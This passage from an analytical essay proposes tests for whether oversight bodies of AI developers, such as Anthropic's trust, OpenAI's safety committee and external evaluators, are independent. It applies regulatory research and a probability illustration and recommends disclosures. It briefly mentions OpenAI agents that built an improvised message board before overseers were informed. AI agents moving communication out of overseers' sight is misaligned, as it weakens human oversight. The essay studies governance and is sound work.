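Chief executives may also stay in their posts because the government chose people it trusted. *The Politicization of Regulatory Agencies* (Ennser-Jedenastik, 2016) examines about 700 senior appointments to more than 100 European regulators. In the fifth of cases with the weakest formal independence, 14% of appointees had ties to a governing party, compared with 35% in the fifth with the strongest. The pattern remained after controlling for differences between countries and for the agency's size and age.

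Party ties do not prove obedience, and an ally of one government may cause trouble for the next. But a controller who can't dismiss an overseer has more reason to choose a friendly one at the start. If nobody needs to pressure that overseer, a long term without conflict will look like independence. An AI developer that gives its overseers secure tenure but picks them itself creates the same ambiguity.

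### Five tests for a single overseer

An overseer's own history is better evidence of whether it is independent than averages across dozens of regulators. Five kinds of event in that history are worth looking for.

The most direct evidence of independence is a decision that goes against the controller's wishes and harms its interests. Hanretty and Koop recount how Valfrid Paulsson, the first head of Sweden's environmental regulator, successfully protested against the government's plan to dam a river. A ruling that barely harms the controller's interests is weaker evidence, because even a timid overseer can safely make it.

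What happens to the overseer afterwards also matters. Portugal's government did not reappoint Abel Mateus, the head of its competition authority, after he had argued with ministers about his pursuit of former state-owned utilities. Hanretty and Koop found few dismissals; governments more often let a term run out, and many chief executives resigned before they could be removed. Counting only dismissals would miss most of the retaliation. Staying in office is strong evidence of independence only after a serious clash.

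A third test is whether the overseer learns about problems before it knows to ask about them. Even an overseer willing to confront the developer can't act on a failed safety test it never hears about.

An overseer can also show independence by publishing, in its own words, findings that embarrass the developer, while there is still time to act on them. The number of reports matters less than whether they contain anything the developer would have preferred to keep quiet.

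Finally, a controller may accept an overseer at first and weaken it later. *National de-delegation in multi-level settings* (Rangoni and Thatcher, 2022) describes how national politicians in Europe politicised regulators after giving them significant powers. The OECD's *Being an Independent Regulator* (2016), which surveyed 48 regulators, warns that undue pressure can come at different points in an agency's life. An overseer shows independence when it publicly opposes a cut to its powers, especially if it succeeds in preventing the cut.

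Each test measures independence from one controller at a time. Gilardi and Maggetti argue that a regulator that depends heavily on politicians should be fairly independent of the industry, because it cannot serve both. That independence is less reassuring when politicians and the industry want the same thing.

An overseer could pass all five tests and still do its job badly. Britain's Financial Services Authority was independent on paper and in practice, according to Gilardi and Maggetti, and it employed more than 2,500 people. It still failed to prevent the 2008 financial crisis, and many critics blamed its light-touch regulation.

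### Anticipated vetoes

An overseer may have no vetoes on record because it would never use one, or because the developer never submits a plan it expects the overseer to refuse. British monarchs no longer veto bills because the power has fallen out of use. An American president may also go a year without a veto, but sometimes because Congress changed a bill in response to a veto threat. When OpenAI's managers shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, they may have expected the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) to object, or may not have thought about the committee at all.

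Suppose, using invented figures, that a body carries out ten reviews and objects to nothing. If the developer submitted all its plans, an independent body would object to 20% of them and a captive body to 2%. If the developer learns what the independent body will refuse and withdraws those plans first, that body's visible objection rate falls to 5%.

| Type of body | Chance of an objection at each review | Chance of no objections in ten reviews |
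|---|---|---|
| Independent, and the developer submits every plan | 20% | 0.107 |
| Independent, and the developer withdraws plans it expects to fail | 5% | 0.599 |
| Captive | 2% | 0.817 |

If the developer submits everything, ten silent reviews are about 7.6 times as likely from a captive body as from an independent one (0.817 ÷ 0.107). An observer who first thought the two equally likely should now put the chance of capture at 88%. If the developer withdraws doubtful plans, the ratio falls to about 1.4 to 1 and the chance of capture to 58%, so the observer learns almost nothing from the silence.

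An overseer that prevents bad plans in this way may be doing its job very well. But a captive overseer can claim the same success, and an outsider who sees only the final decisions cannot check that claim.

Objections are also hard to interpret unless outsiders know how many reviews there were. On the first set of assumptions, exactly two objections in ten reviews favour independence by about 20 to 1, but exactly two in 40 favour capture by about 22 to 1. The SSC's two formal requests for delay are therefore hard to weigh without knowing how many models the committee had reviewed.

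### Five overseers compared

The table applies the tests to five overseers of technology companies. "No public evidence" means that outsiders cannot tell whether an overseer passes or fails the test.

| Overseer | Costly decision against a controller | Position afterwards | Bad news received unasked | Adverse findings published | Resistance to a change in mandate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's LTBT | No public evidence | Not tested | Anthropic has promised regular safety reports; no public evidence of what they contain | No public evidence | No public evidence |
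| OpenAI's SSC | Two formal requests for delay; cost unknown | Chair kept his post, but had met no pushback | No public evidence that staff reported the warnings before the Hugging Face attack | No public evidence; the requests for delay came out in court | No public evidence |
| Embedded evaluators at OpenAI | Apollo Research criticised its access during its pilot | OpenAI made a new agreement with METR after critical findings | Partly; METR got the fuller set of transcripts only on its third visit | Yes, with redactions | Apollo disputes its scope; METR accepted a narrower one than it had proposed |
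| Meta's Oversight Board | Overrules Meta on posts, at little cost to Meta | Meta added money in 2022, after the first rulings | No; Meta changed its policies in 2025 without first seeking the Board's opinion | Yes | No public evidence |
| US government's AI testing centre | No public evidence | Not tested | No public evidence; it cannot compel access | The administration stopped publication in June 2026 | No public evidence |

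Of this group, the LTBT and the SSC have the strongest legal powers over a developer, but there is less public evidence of their independence than of the evaluators' or the Oversight Board's. This is partly because evaluators and the Oversight Board publish as part of their work, while trustees and directors usually work in private. A trust that privately persuaded a chief executive to delay a model might have achieved more than an evaluator that published a critical report, but the table would not show it.

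The evaluators' record is also uneven. METR's return to OpenAI is good evidence that an evaluator does not always lose access after a critical report. But if helping METR was part of why OpenAI dismissed the three researchers, the criticism harmed employees rather than the evaluator, and a test of independence that considered only METR's position would miss that harm.

The US testing centre comes closest to a clear failure, because its controller stopped it from publishing. This is little evidence that its staff lacked courage. They may have objected privately, and if they had protested publicly, they could have lost their jobs without getting the reports restored.

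### Staged conflict

Visible objections are useful evidence of independence only if they are genuine. A developer that wants its overseer to look independent could welcome an occasional objection to something unimportant. It might even submit a plan it had already decided to drop, so that the overseer could object to it. The overseer's members also gain from a reputation for toughness, so both sides could benefit from a small public dispute.

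Staged disputes would make every objection weaker evidence of independence. In the illustration above, an independent body is ten times as likely as a captive one to object in a given review (20% versus 2%). If the captive body stages enough disputes to object in 10% of reviews, the independent body is only twice as likely to object.

The objection is serious, but some conflicts are much harder to stage than others. The SSC's requests for delay came out in a lawsuit against OpenAI, so they did not begin as publicity. Apollo's complaint about its access embarrassed OpenAI and provoked an annoyed reply from the company's research chief, so it seems unlikely that the two planned it to advertise OpenAI's openness.

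Companies' lawsuits against a regulator are also some evidence of its independence, because they are expensive to fake. Thatcher's *Regulation after delegation* found considerable legal conflict between regulators and companies in some European countries. A company that pays lawyers for years to fight a decision probably objects to it, although the decision might concern a detail while the regulator leaves the company's main business alone.

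The harm a dispute does to the company is therefore the best sign that it wasn't staged. A delay of several months to a model the company has already advertised is much stronger evidence than a delay of a day or two. Who revealed the dispute and whether the controller gave way also matter. A dispute that emerges through a court or a former employee is less likely to be staged than one announced in a company's press release.

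A real conflict between an overseer and a developer does not necessarily show that the overseer has good judgment. The overseer might object to a release because it misunderstood a safety test, or because a rival company or a government wanted the release to fail. Outsiders need to know the reasons for an objection to assess it.

### Disclosures that would strengthen the tests

The most useful disclosure about decisions against a controller would be a yearly count of everything the overseer reviewed, with the number of objections, the length of each delay and what the developer changed. The count should include plans that the developer withdrew or altered after talking to the overseer, since it may have expected a veto. Keeping the developer's first proposal alongside the final one would show the overseer's influence even if the overseer never formally refused a plan.

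Overseers could publish the reason whenever a member leaves or is not reappointed. Departing members should be free to give their own account, since the official reason for a forced resignation is often euphemistic. Evaluators could report when a developer ends or declines to renew an arrangement with them.

The best way to test whether an overseer is kept informed would be to compare dates. For each serious incident, a developer could state when its staff first noticed a problem and when they told the overseer. OpenAI's staff first noticed the agents' improvised message board in May 2026. If the SSC heard about it then, without having to ask, it was well informed. If it first heard in late July, its power to intervene had been of little use until then.

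Evaluators who already disclose redactions could also give the date they finished the report, because a long delay before publication can protect a company as well as a redaction can.

To make changes in mandate visible, Anthropic could publish the Trust Agreement, and OpenAI could publish the board resolution and contract that set out the SSC's authority. Each amendment should come with a statement from the overseer on whether it agreed. Anthropic's share sale would be a good occasion for such a statement because it changes who can overrule the trust. If the trustees agreed to that change, they could explain why. If they opposed it and lost, saying so would give the public evidence about both their independence and their power.

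Some of this can reasonably stay private for a time, because members may speak more frankly if their words won't be published immediately, and details of an unreleased model could help competitors. The US Federal Reserve faces a similar problem and releases full transcripts of its interest-rate meetings after about five years. That is too long in AI, so oversight bodies could publish counts and dates every year, since these reveal few secrets, and publish the reasons for each decision once the model is released or abandoned.

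Publishing a count of objections would also make overseers more tempted to stage them, since they could raise the total by objecting to trivial things. The count is therefore useful only alongside the length of each delay and the reasons for it.
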